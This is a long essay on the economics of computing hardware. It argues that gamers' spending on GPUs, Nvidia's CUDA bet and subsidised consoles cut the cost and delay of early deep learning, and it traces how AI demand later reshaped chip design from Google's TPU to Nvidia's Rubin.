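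| 2009 | $3.42 billion | –$30 million | 34.3% | 39.8% |
| 2010 | $3.33 billion | –$68 million | 35.4% | 38.3% |
| 2011 | $3.54 billion | $253 million | 39.8% | 44.9% |

In fiscal 2008, the first full year after the GeForce 8800, Nvidia's new chips already included CUDA's hardware, and the company reported its highest gross margin up to then. If CUDA had added 50% to the cost of everything Nvidia sold that year, the margin without it would have been about 64%, well above anything the company achieved even by fiscal 2016. Huang's 50% therefore can't be right for the whole company, though he may have been thinking of particular chips or of a forecast from before the launch.

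Margins did collapse in the next two years. The defect explains about half of the fall in fiscal 2009. In its filings, Nvidia attributes the rest to other causes, such as the recession and price competition, and doesn't mention CUDA. If CUDA had caused the entire remaining shortfall from the fiscal 2008 level, it would have cost Nvidia about $440 million over fiscal 2009 and 2010. Its true effect on margins in those years was probably smaller, though this estimate leaves out the salaries of CUDA's programmers, which count as research spending.

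Huang also remembers the fall in the share price as worse than it was. The lowest price in Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010) is $5.75, in the winter of 2008–09. With about 542 million shares, the company was still worth $3.1 billion. Shareholders nevertheless lost 69% between January 2008 and January 2009, while an index of semiconductor companies lost 40%. The difference shouldn't be attributed to CUDA alone, because in that period Nvidia was also dealing with the defect, and its share of the market for separate laptop GPUs fell from 75% to 63%.

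Nvidia told its shareholders that gross margin had recovered to 51.4% in fiscal 2012. It reached 56.1% in fiscal 2016. Intel's payments for a patent licence, agreed in 2011, account for a few points of this. Nvidia credits much of the later improvement to sales of expensive gaming GPUs, which grew by more than 30% in both fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2016. All of those cards ran CUDA, and gamers were by then buying enough of them at high prices to cover whatever it added to their cost.

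### Consoles sold below cost

Sony sold the computing power in the PlayStation 3 for less than it cost, expecting to earn the money back on games. When the console launched in late 2006, the research firm iSuppli estimated that the $599 model cost about $840 to make. Sony had designed its main processor, the Cell, with Toshiba and IBM. The chip combined one ordinary core with a set of simpler ones for fast arithmetic. Sony at first let users install the Linux operating system, which gave them access to six of the simpler cores. Together, those six could do about 150 billion operations per second.

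In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory connected about 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles into a cluster for roughly $2 million, which its staff estimated was at most a tenth of the price of a comparable supercomputer. A laboratory that buys consoles but no games leaves the manufacturer with the loss, so this was a subsidy in the ordinary sense, although the PlayStation 3 had become much cheaper to make by then.

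Sony removed the PlayStation 3's Linux option in a software update in April 2010. From then on, a cluster could run only for as long as its owners avoided the update and found old consoles for spare parts. The console also had only 256 MB of main memory, Linux programs could not use its graphics chip, and its Cell processor was notoriously hard to program. Researchers who learned to program it gained a skill they would have little use for later. CUDA programmers were in a much better position, because Nvidia wanted their business and kept their old programs running on new cards.

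### How exogenous was the supply?

By 2010, scientists' needs as well as gamers' determined what went into a GPU. Climate models and molecular simulations run for millions of steps, and rounding errors build up, so scientists wanted double precision (FP64), which uses 64-bit numbers with about 16 significant digits. They also wanted error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair a bit that has flipped by accident. Games need neither, because one wrong pixel for a sixtieth of a second doesn't matter to players.

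Nvidia described its Fermi generation of 2010 as "the foundation for computational GPUs" as well as a graphics product in its fiscal 2010 report. The GeForce cards used the same silicon as the scientific Tesla cards, but Nvidia limited their speed in double-precision (FP64) arithmetic to a quarter of what the chip could do and left out error correction. Gamers were buying chips with circuits they could not fully use. The GTX 580 cards used to train AlexNet belonged to this generation.

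| Feature | Main customers in mind | Value for early neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Many parallel arithmetic units, FP32, fast memory | Gamers | Essential |
| Shared memory, writing to any address, programming in C | Scientists and engineers | High |
| FP64 | Scientists | Low |
| Error-correcting memory | Scientists and data centres | Low |

Public money also played a part. DARPA helped fund the Stanford research that produced Brook, and governments bought early scientific GPUs. Tianhe-1A, a Chinese state supercomputer, used more than 7,000 Tesla cards, according to Nvidia's fiscal 2011 report. Such orders brought prestige, but they would not have sustained a chip company. Even at $3,000 per card, 7,000 cards come to $21 million, or 0.6% of Nvidia's revenue that year. Similarly, IBM built a version of the Cell with much faster double precision for Roadrunner, a US government machine that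 in 2008 became the first supercomputer to exceed a million billion operations per second, but the chip's basic design came from a games console.

Gamers seem to have paid for the chip, and Nvidia's shareholders for the bet on computing. Gamers' demand produced the parallel processors, 32-bit arithmetic and fast memory, and their purchases covered most of the research. CUDA was an extra expense that, by Huang's account, gamers would not pay for, so at first it came out of profits. Huang says the size of a company's market limits how much research it can afford, and gives this as one reason Nvidia had to expand beyond a narrow accelerator. But the expansion depended on games, because GeForce provided both the chip that CUDA ran on and the profits that Nvidia risked on it.

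None of this supply was a response to demand from AI, because Nvidia was betting on other customers. Its 2009 report mentions molecular dynamics, medical imaging and financial risk as uses for CUDA, and Chevron and General Mills among the customers, but gives no example involving neural networks. Hooker's "hardware fluke" is still a good description of what happened to AI, even though by 2007 Nvidia had deliberately spent years preparing for general computing on GPUs.

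If Nvidia had stuck to graphics and never released CUDA, neural networks would most likely still have reached GPUs, but later and in fewer laboratories. Researchers had already used shaders to run a neural network on a GPU in 2004, and OpenCL, a rival to CUDA that also worked on other companies' chips, arrived within about two years of it. The processors of 2006 would probably have existed anyway, because Microsoft's new graphics standard for games encouraged the unified design. Without the games market, however, it is hard to see who would have paid for the hardware before the AI market could.

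## How much did gaming GPUs save early deep learning?

From 2004 to 2013, researchers who moved neural networks from CPUs to games hardware reported anything from no gain to speed-ups of thousands of times. Most of the high figures come from comparisons with CPU programs that used only a small part of the CPU's capacity. Against well-written CPU code, a gaming card was probably 3 to 7 times as fast at training a large network. It was also cheap. Its speed and low price may have saved a laboratory with a few thousand dollars several years of waiting for better CPUs.

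### First attempts with shaders

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to find text in images. Their network classified pixels as text or background, using windows of 11×11 pixels. A single window is far too little work for a graphics card, so they combined many windows into one matrix and had the card multiply it by the matrix of weights, using the drawing trick that other scientists had worked out for linear algebra. They reported a 20-fold speed-up over an unnamed CPU. Preparing the textures took 88% of the card's time and the arithmetic only 12%. But the card only ran a network that had already been trained. Training takes longer and needs more precise numbers.

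In their 2005 paper *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard moved training to the GPU. Buck had developed Brook, and the other two worked at Microsoft. One of the three had seen several machine-learning projects fail on analog chips and other special hardware. They considered a GPU less risky because a high-end card cost only $200–500 and the next generation would run the same program faster.

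They trained a network to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the largest size they tried, a GeForce 6800 Ultra was 3.3 times as fast as their own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's library of mathematical routines made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as the improved version. With 200 hidden neurons, the Pentium was faster. An ATI Radeon X800 ran at 7.0 times the speed of the original program. However, it calculated with 24-bit numbers, so rounding erased many of the small changes to the weights, and the trained network made about twice as many mistakes.

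A year later, Simard and his Microsoft colleagues Chellapilla and Puri tried convolutional networks, whose small filters require a CPU to run a huge number of very short loops. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), they copied each patch of the image into a row of one big matrix, so that a whole layer became a single matrix multiplication. According to a summary by OpenGenus, a computing-education site, they tested this on MNIST and on a set of 94 Latin characters. The GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as ordinary code. Most of that speedup came from the rearrangement and a good matrix library, which together made the CPU alone 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. The GPU itself contributed a further factor of about 1.3.

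In 2006, then, a company with good programmers had little reason to buy graphics cards for neural networks, but the cards were worth watching. Steinkraus and colleagues noted that the latest generation had doubled the speed of their program, and that GPUs were improving faster than CPUs.

### Larger networks with CUDA

CUDA made GPUs much easier to program, and the reported speed-ups rose sharply. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009) trained deep belief networks on a GeForce GTX 280. These networks learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data, in this case small patches of photographs. They compared the GPU with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running Goto BLAS, one of the fastest matrix libraries available.

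| Weights in the layer | CPU time per million examples | GPU time per million examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The jump in speed-up from 16 to 68 is suspicious. Between those two layer sizes, the number of weights grows 8.8-fold and the GPU's time grows 7.5-fold, about as expected. The CPU's time grows 31-fold. Raina and colleagues attribute the high figures to GPUs handling large matrices more efficiently, but that accounts for a gain of less than 20% here. The rest comes from the CPU program taking more time per weight, which they do not explain. If its time had grown in proportion to the weights, the speed-up for the largest layer would have been about 19.

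In the same work, the GPU's speedup was smaller on networks whose neurons connect only to small overlapping patches of the image (about 10 times) and on a method called sparse coding (5 to 15 times). Raina and colleagues also found that moving data to the card could take far longer than calculating with it. Multiplying two 1000×1000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the card spent only 0.5% of that time on arithmetic. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

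The practical gain was still large. Training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights fell from several weeks to around a day. The comparable networks cited from earlier papers had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues used the extra speed to try more designs in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation* (2009). When a vision model performed badly, nobody could tell whether the idea was wrong or someone had picked the wrong number of filters. So they generated 7,500 three-layer models with random settings, trained each on video clips and tested which ones could tell cars from planes. This took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles. They estimated that a conventional program on hardware of the same cost would have needed more than two years. They report that a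 single console was 222 times faster than one CPU core running a standard filtering function in MATLAB, a program for technical calculations. Nvidia graphics cards were thousands of times faster than the same baseline, by their measurements.

In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan's group at the research institute IDSIA trained a few big networks for a long time. Cireşan and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, set the MNIST record with plain backpropagation on a GTX 280, which trained the networks more than 40 times as fast as a CPU. The card made up to 5 billion weight updates per second, and a network needed more than 10^15. That works out at a little over two days of training, compared with three months on the CPU. The group concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition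 with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed-up of more than 50 times and 7.5 billion updates per second.

The group also wrote GPU code for convolutional networks of many different shapes. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used it in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) to achieve the best published results on two collections of object images, with error rates of 2.53% on NORB (photographs of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR10 (tiny colour photographs).

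Elsewhere, similar programs gave very different speed-ups. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009), from the University of Bonn, reported a speed-up of two orders of magnitude. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig, 2010), from Innsbruck, found speed-ups of 2 to 24 times, depending on the network. Some figures were hearsay. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, a University of Toronto report, mentions a 100-fold speed-up that its author had heard about from LeCun, who had heard about it from students in California.

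### Two cards, twelve cards and 16,000 cores

AlexNet came from Toronto too. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained its 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs, in about 90 passes through the collection. This took five to six days on two GTX 580s, and they did not publish a CPU comparison. They wrote that their results should improve if they waited for faster GPUs and larger datasets, so they were counting on somebody else to provide the faster chips.

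Google attempted something similarly ambitious without GPUs. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. The network became famous for a neuron that responded to cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total.

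Coates and colleagues then trained networks of the same size in a couple of days on three machines (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). "COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing. Each machine had four GPUs, making 12 in all, although Hooker gives the hardware as two CPU cores and four GPUs. The GPUs were GTX 680s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. With 16 such machines, the team could train a network of 11 billion weights.

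The chips explain only part of how 12 graphics cards could replace 16,000 cores. A server core of that period could do roughly 20 billion operations per second, so Google's cluster had a theoretical peak of about 320 trillion. Twelve GTX 680s had a peak of about 37 trillion. Google's cluster took longer even though its theoretical peak was nearly nine times as high.

Google's cluster lacked a quick way to share results. A thousand machines on an ordinary network spend much of their time waiting for each other's updates. Coates and colleagues used far fewer machines and connected them with InfiniBand, a fast network technology from supercomputing. Gaming cards helped keep the number of machines down by packing so much arithmetic into each one, but InfiniBand did not come from the gaming market.

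### How good was the CPU code?

In 2010, Intel engineers challenged the claim that GPUs were 100 times as fast as CPUs. They took 14 common calculations with plenty of parallel work, optimised the programs for both kinds of chip, and compared a GTX 280 with Intel's quad-core Core i7-960. The GTX 280 was only 2.5 times as fast on average. It was a little under 4 times as fast in matrix multiplication, the most relevant case for neural networks.

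A gap of that size can look like 40 times or more when the CPU program uses only part of the chip. The i7-960 has four cores, and each can apply one instruction to four numbers at a time. A program that uses one core and handles one number at a time uses only 1/16 of that capacity. If the GPU is 2.5 times as fast as the whole CPU, it will look 2.5 × 16 = 40 times as fast against that program. The gap looks wider still if the program reads memory in an inefficient order.

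Intel had an interest in the result because it sold CPUs, not graphics cards, for such work. Its engineers also chose a card from 2008 and a CPU from 2009, although Nvidia was selling a faster card by the time they published. Nvidia replied that Intel had just admitted GPUs were up to 14 times as fast. None of this affects the main criticism, which Steinkraus and colleagues had confirmed on their own program five years earlier.

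The same reasoning applies to the other experiments. The last column of this table gives measured values for the two Microsoft papers and estimates for the other three.

| Work | Hardware | CPU baseline | Reported speed-up | Speed-up over good CPU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Gaming GPU | Ordinary CPU code | 3.1–4.1 | 1.3 |
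| Raina and colleagues | GTX 280 | Dual-core CPU, 3.16 GHz | 13–73 | About 6 |
| Pinto and colleagues | PlayStation 3 | One core, MATLAB | 222 | About 2 |
| Cireşan and colleagues (2010) | GTX 280 | Standard CPU | Over 40 | About 13 |

Raina and colleagues' training method needs about 10 operations per weight for each example. This implies that, on the largest layer, their GPU did about 260 billion operations per second and their CPU less than 4 billion. But a dual-core chip of that type had a peak of about 50 billion. The Intel team got about 90% of the peak out of its CPU in matrix multiplication. At 90% of its own peak, the dual-core chip would have done 45 billion, about a sixth of the GPU's speed.

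Pinto and colleagues' factor of 222 is a more extreme case. Nearly all of it came from careful programming and from comparing a whole console with one core of a PC's main chip. The PC had a Core 2 Quad Q9450, whose four cores together had a peak speed of 85 billion operations per second. Linux programs on a PlayStation 3 had a peak of about 150 billion, less than twice as many.

Cireşan and colleagues had better grounds for claiming a large speed-up. Their program adjusted the weights after every picture, so the chip had to read every weight from memory again for the next one. Memory speed therefore mattered more than arithmetic speed. The GTX 280 could read 141 GB per second, whereas a CPU like the Q9450 could read less than 11, which justifies a speed-up of about 13 times. Training on batches of pictures would have reduced the advantage, because the chip could then have used each weight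 many times before fetching the next.

Criticism of the baselines can go too far, however. Most laboratories did not have Intel's engineers, and plenty of researchers used MATLAB. Researchers whose alternative to a GPU was a slow CPU program did get a 40-fold speed-up. But much of it came from rewriting the program, which they could also have done for a CPU, so only the remainder counts as a benefit from the games market. A list of speed-ups from Nvidia, which Thompson and Spanuth reproduce, still gives more than 35 times for AlexNet, several years after the first experiments.

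### What the hardware cost

Another way to measure the saving is to price AlexNet's computing power in other forms. These are approximate list prices at launch, with peak speeds in FP32, the number format AlexNet used.

| Hardware | Price | Trillion operations per second | Price per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 580 (late 2010) | $499 | 1.58 | $316 |
| Tesla C2050 (2010) | $2,499 | 1.03 | $2,430 |
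| Core i7-2600K, a desktop CPU (2011) | $317 | 0.22 | $1,460 |
| Two Xeon E5-2670s, server CPUs (2012) | $3,104 | 0.67 | $4,660 |

The $499 version of the GTX 580 had 1.5 GB of memory. Krizhevsky's 3 GB cards cost more, perhaps $600, or $380 per trillion operations per second. At that price, a Tesla with the same generation of silicon and also 3 GB was more than 6 times as expensive for the same speed. Server CPUs were about 12 times as expensive and a desktop CPU about 4 times, before counting the rest of the computer.

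The Tesla's price shows how much a laboratory saved by buying the gaming version of the chip. But gamers had also paid for most of the Tesla's development, so its price can't be used to estimate what a GPU would have cost in a world without them. CPUs are the better comparison for that world.

Matching the speed of two GTX 580s would have taken about 15 desktop CPUs. If each complete PC cost $800, which is a guess, that would have come to around $12,000, compared with about $2,000 for one PC with two graphics cards. About ten Xeon server chips would also have matched the two cards, for about $15,000 plus the cost of the servers. Saving $10,000 or $15,000 would have mattered little to Google, but a lot to a graduate student's project. The 15 PCs would also have been much worse for training a single network. Raina and colleagues point out that each update to the weights depends on the previous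 ones, which makes the training hard to divide among many computers. Google needed special software to do it.

A laboratory could have trained AlexNet in 2012 without a GPU. If the CPUs had reached the same share of their peak speed as the GPUs did, training would have taken about 80 days on the desktop chip, or 26 days on the pair of Xeons. Inventing AlexNet that way would have been much harder, because researchers have to try many designs before they find one that works. Twenty complete training runs would have taken less than four months on the GPUs, at five and a half days each, but more than four years on the desktop chip.

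### How many years of waiting?

CPUs would eventually have caught up. If they get faster by a fraction λ each year, then after t years they are (1 + λ)^t times as fast. Setting this equal to the speed-up s of a GPU and solving for t gives the number of years that someone without a GPU has to wait for the same speed:

t = ln s / ln(1 + λ)

The answer depends heavily on λ. The US price statistics used in the break-even model give only 8% a year after 2008, while the measure of speed alone gives about 22% a year after 2005. Both are probably too low for neural networks, because they mainly reflect office programs and other software that benefits little from extra cores or from instructions that handle several numbers at once. The Q9450, which cost $316 in March 2008, had a peak of 85 billion operations per second, and the i7-2600K, which cost $317 in January 2011, had a peak of 218 billion.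 For programs that can use the added capacity, this is an improvement of about 39% a year.

| GPU speed-up | Wait at 8% a year | Wait at 22% a year | Wait at 39% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 11.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 4 times | 18.0 years | 7.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 29.9 years | 11.6 years | 7.0 years |
| 50 times | 50.8 years | 19.7 years | 11.9 years |

If we use Intel's factor of 4 for matrix multiplication and the two higher growth rates, gaming GPUs saved about 4 to 7 years. The price comparison with a desktop CPU gives much the same result. Anyone could have gained part of the 50-fold speed-up immediately by rewriting their CPU code, so the wait of 20 years or more that it implies is not credible.

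Even 4 to 7 years is better treated as an upper limit on how long the breakthrough would have been delayed, because the formula assumes that a laboratory keeps its budget and schedule fixed and just waits. It could instead have let each training run take longer, or looked for methods that needed less calculation. A rich laboratory could have bought more CPUs, as Google did.

Other parallel chips might also have filled the gap. Intel began selling the Xeon Phi to supercomputing centres at the end of 2012. It had about 60 simple cores and a peak speed of about 2 trillion FP32 operations per second. It cost more than $2,000, so it would have been a poor substitute for a $500 gaming card, but far better than waiting until 2018. But it isn't a clean example of progress without games, because Intel had developed it from an abandoned graphics chip.

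One effect works in the other direction. AlexNet's victory persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks, and they improved the methods and the software, so a later victory would have delayed that work too. The formula cannot include this effect, which would have to be large to outweigh the others, given that Google was already training a billion-connection network on CPUs in 2012.

### Who gained most

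Google and Microsoft could have managed without gaming cards. In Microsoft researchers' tests in 2005 and 2006, GPUs were only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code, and Google had thousands of machines that it needed for its other business anyway.

Small university groups had neither the machines nor the money to rent them. Most of the early work came from such groups in Seoul, Stanford, Lugano, Bonn, Innsbruck and Toronto, each with a few cards or consoles. They had many more ideas than they could afford to test on CPUs. Cheap cards let them compete with companies, and in the autumn of 2012 three people in Toronto won the ImageNet contest on hardware a keen gamer could have owned.

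## When did AI begin to steer chip design?

The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 had no circuits designed for neural networks. In 2015 Google installed a chip in its data centres that could do almost nothing except run neural networks. Nvidia added its first feature for neural networks to a GPU in 2016 and its first dedicated circuit in 2017. At first these additions did little harm to other users. Nvidia's top data-centre chips began to drop graphics functions around 2020, and scientists did not lose performance until 2024.

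### Why fewer bits mean more calculations

AI users mostly wanted less precision, meaning fewer bits per number. A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. Two 4-bit numbers need 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products, two 8-bit numbers need 64 and two 16-bit numbers need 256. Halving the number of bits therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size.

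A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and significant digits, and only the significant digits need multiplying bit by bit. FP64 has 53 significant bits, FP32 has 24 and FP16 has 11, so a multiplication takes 2,809, 576 or 121 one-bit products respectively.

Halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's speed, because wires, registers and memory traffic shrink in proportion to the number of bits, not to its square. For example, each FP32 core in Nvidia's Tesla P100 of 2016 can perform two FP16 operations at once, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*. The chip has 3,584 cores running at 1.48 GHz, and each can multiply and add in one cycle, so it does 3,584 × 1.48 billion × 2 = 10.6 trillion FP32 operations per second. With two FP16 numbers packed into each core, it does 21.2 trillion. The memory also delivers twice as many numbers per second,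 since each takes up half the space.

Short formats are very coarse. The usual 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. Chips compensate by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. If the factor is 0.02, the largest possible value is 0.12, and a weight of 0.07 is rounded to 0.06 or 0.08. Such rounding would soon ruin a climate simulation, but it does less harm in a neural network because each neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out. To preserve the tiny adjustments made in training, programs usually keep a copy of the weights in FP32 and use the short formats only for the multiplications.

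### Google builds its own chip

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) recall in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006. But so few programs could use one that Google could run them almost for free on its data centres' spare capacity. The voice-search forecast of 2013 led Google to buy ordinary GPUs for training and rush to develop its own chip for inference, which means running trained networks. Google aimed for ten times as much performance for the money as a GPU gave. It designed, built and installed the first TPU within 15 months, and announced it in May 2016 after using it for about a year.

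For inference, 8-bit whole numbers are usually precise enough. Jouppi and colleagues note that multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 multipliers running at 700 MHz. Each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the chip's peak speed is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs flow through it, and each cell adds its product to a running total and passes the total on. This avoids many reads and writes to the on-chip memory, which use far more energy than the arithmetic. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

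Google tested the TPU on six programs representing 95% of its inference work. On average the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel server CPU, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because the K80 used a 2012 design without fast 8-bit arithmetic and Google ran it below its maximum clock speed. Google also excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because their internal memory lacked error correction. Still, the K80 was what Google could sensibly have bought for its servers at the time. It did badly mainly because a GPU needs large batches of requests to keep its cores busy, and people using voice search won't wait while a server collects them.

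Slow memory held back the first TPU on four of the six programs. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that GDDR5, the memory on the K80, would have tripled the speed the TPU achieved in practice. GDDR5 was developed for graphics cards, so even the TPU would have benefited from technology that gamers had paid for.

The second TPU, in 2017, could also train networks. It used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range as FP32 but fewer significant digits than FP16. Nvidia later adopted the format. Amazon announced an inference chip, Inferentia, in 2018 and a training chip, Trainium, in 2020. Meta and Microsoft presented their own accelerators in 2023. By late 2025, such chips were a serious alternative to GPUs for the largest buyers. That October, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and OpenAI and Broadcom announced an accelerator designed by OpenAI, with installation to begin in the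 second half of 2026. Amazon's Trainium3 followed in December 2025 and Microsoft's Maia 200, which calculates in FP8 and FP4, in January 2026. None of these chips has graphics circuits, so their owners need AI work to justify the whole cost of designing them.

### Nvidia's chips from Pascal to Rubin

Nvidia changed its GPUs more gradually. The table shows peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, using whichever of the chip's circuits is fastest. Most of the figures come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia Pascal P100 architecture deep dive*, Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) and *NVIDIA* (undated), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Nvidia often advertises higher speeds, because since 2020 its chips have been able to skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four weights are zero. The table excludes this speedup.

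| Chip | Year | FP64 | FP16 | Shorter formats | FP16 speed ÷ FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (Kepler) | 2013 | 1.7 | 5.0 | – | 3 |
| M40 (Maxwell) | 2015 | 0.2 | 6.8 | – | 32 |
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 5.3 | 21 | – | 4 |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 | – | 16 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | – | 16 |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 67 | 990 | FP8: 1,979 | 15 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 37 | 2,250 | FP4: 9,000 | 61 |
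| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 1.25 | 2,250 | FP4: 14,000 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 4,000 | FP4: 35,000 | 121 |

Pascal brought three changes that helped neural networks: fast FP16, HBM (high-bandwidth memory) and NVLink. HBM is stacked memory chips beside the processor. The P100's connection to this memory is 4,096 bits wide, compared with 384 bits on the M40, and HBM provides about three times the bandwidth of graphics memory for the same power. NVLink is a fast connection that lets several GPUs work on one network together. *Pascal GPU with NVLink* (Danskin and Foley, 2016) gives a reason for each of seven new features inside the P100, and only fast FP16 has "Deep Learning" as its reason.

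Volta introduced the Tensor Core, a circuit that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third. OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018), a set of workshop slides from a US government supercomputing centre, gives the operation as D = AB + C. A and B are in FP16, but the sums can be in FP32, which limits rounding errors. Multiplying the two matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications, each followed by an addition, and a Tensor Core does them all in one clock cycle. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores and runs at up to 1.53 GHz, so its peak is 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion operations per second. Its ordinary cores peak at about 16 trillion in FP32. Much of the advantage comes from doing more work per instruction, because fetching and decoding an instruction can use more energy than a single multiplication.

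Ampere's Tensor Cores added two number formats, bfloat16 and a shortened form of FP32, and the ability to skip zeros. They could also do FP64 arithmetic, which helped scientists. But Ampere's A100 chip lacks some graphics hardware, including display outputs and circuits for ray tracing, which games use to simulate light. Hopper added FP8 and could switch between FP8 and 16-bit numbers in transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Only 2 of the 66 processor clusters in Hopper's H100 chip can run the shader programs that draw a game.

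With Blackwell, Nvidia began to improve AI performance at the expense of scientific computing. The B200 added FP4 but did FP64 matrix multiplication at little more than half the H100's speed, and the B300 cut FP64 speed by a further 97%. Rubin brought it back to roughly the B200's level. Rubin's first production shipments came in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia describes Rubin as a chip for AI agents, which reason through many steps and keep long texts in memory.

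Slides from a talk hosted by the computing society ACM show that inference speed on individual Nvidia chips rose 317-fold from 2012 to 2020. This figure can make progress look faster than it was, because it compares FP32 on the first chip with shorter 8-bit whole numbers and skipped zeros on the last. Ordinary FP32 arithmetic became only about five times faster over those years. The remaining factor of about 64 came from Tensor Cores, shorter numbers and skipping zeros, all of which Nvidia added with AI in mind.

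### How sharp was the turn in 2016?

Before Pascal, Nvidia adapted its software and marketing to AI researchers but still sold them a gaming chip. In September 2014 it released cuDNN, a free library of fast routines for neural networks, and in 2015 it marketed the M40 for deep learning. The M40 used the same chip as the Titan X gaming card, which explains why its FP64 was so slow.

Companies also made the hardware decisions well before they released the chips, because a GPU takes several years to design. Huang was already promoting Pascal's FP16 for deep learning in March 2015, so Nvidia must have settled on it by then. Google had decided in 2013 to build its own AI chip.

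Scientific computing influenced Pascal at least as much as AI did. Six of the seven programs in Danskin and Foley's performance chart are scientific simulations, and the seventh is AlexNet. The P100 was 25 times as fast as the M40 at FP64 arithmetic, which would have been an odd priority for a chip aimed mainly at neural networks. NVLink could also connect the GPU to IBM's processors. In November 2014 the US Department of Energy had announced $325 million for two supercomputers, Summit and Sierra, that would combine IBM's processors with Nvidia's future Volta GPUs. Volta therefore had a large scientific customer nearly three years before it came out. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) recount how scientists had shaped Nvidia's earlier chips.

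Nvidia's turn toward AI is better dated to 2017 than to 2016. Pascal's doubling of FP16 speed in existing cores was a fairly small addition, whereas Volta's Tensor Cores took up space on a very large chip, and few simulations at the time could use low-precision matrix multiplication. Even so, Volta's FP64 was about 50% faster than Pascal's. Nvidia was adding AI hardware to a scientific chip, and could still serve both scientific and AI customers well.

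### Twenty years of data-centre GPUs

Emanuele Del Sozzo, Martin Fleming, Kenneth Flamm and Neil Thompson measured the longer trend in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They collected specifications for 102 GPUs, from the first CUDA cards of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each measure, where t is the year, and calculated the doubling time as ln 2/β. They used theoretical peak speeds, taking the Tensor Core figure for chips that had Tensor Cores and the ordinary-core figure for the rest. For GPUs from before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, they used FP32 speed in place of FP16. The last column of the table shows the growth over a decade that each doubling time implies.

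| Measure | Doubling time (years) | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 | 127× |
| FP32 speed | 1.67 | 63× |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 cores | 2.05 | 29× |
| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 cores | 3.79 | 6× |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 8× |
| Release price | 5.03 | 4× |
| Power consumption | 15 | 1.6× |

FP16 speed per dollar grew by about 41% a year, doubling roughly every two years. The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its top chips and large buyers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations.

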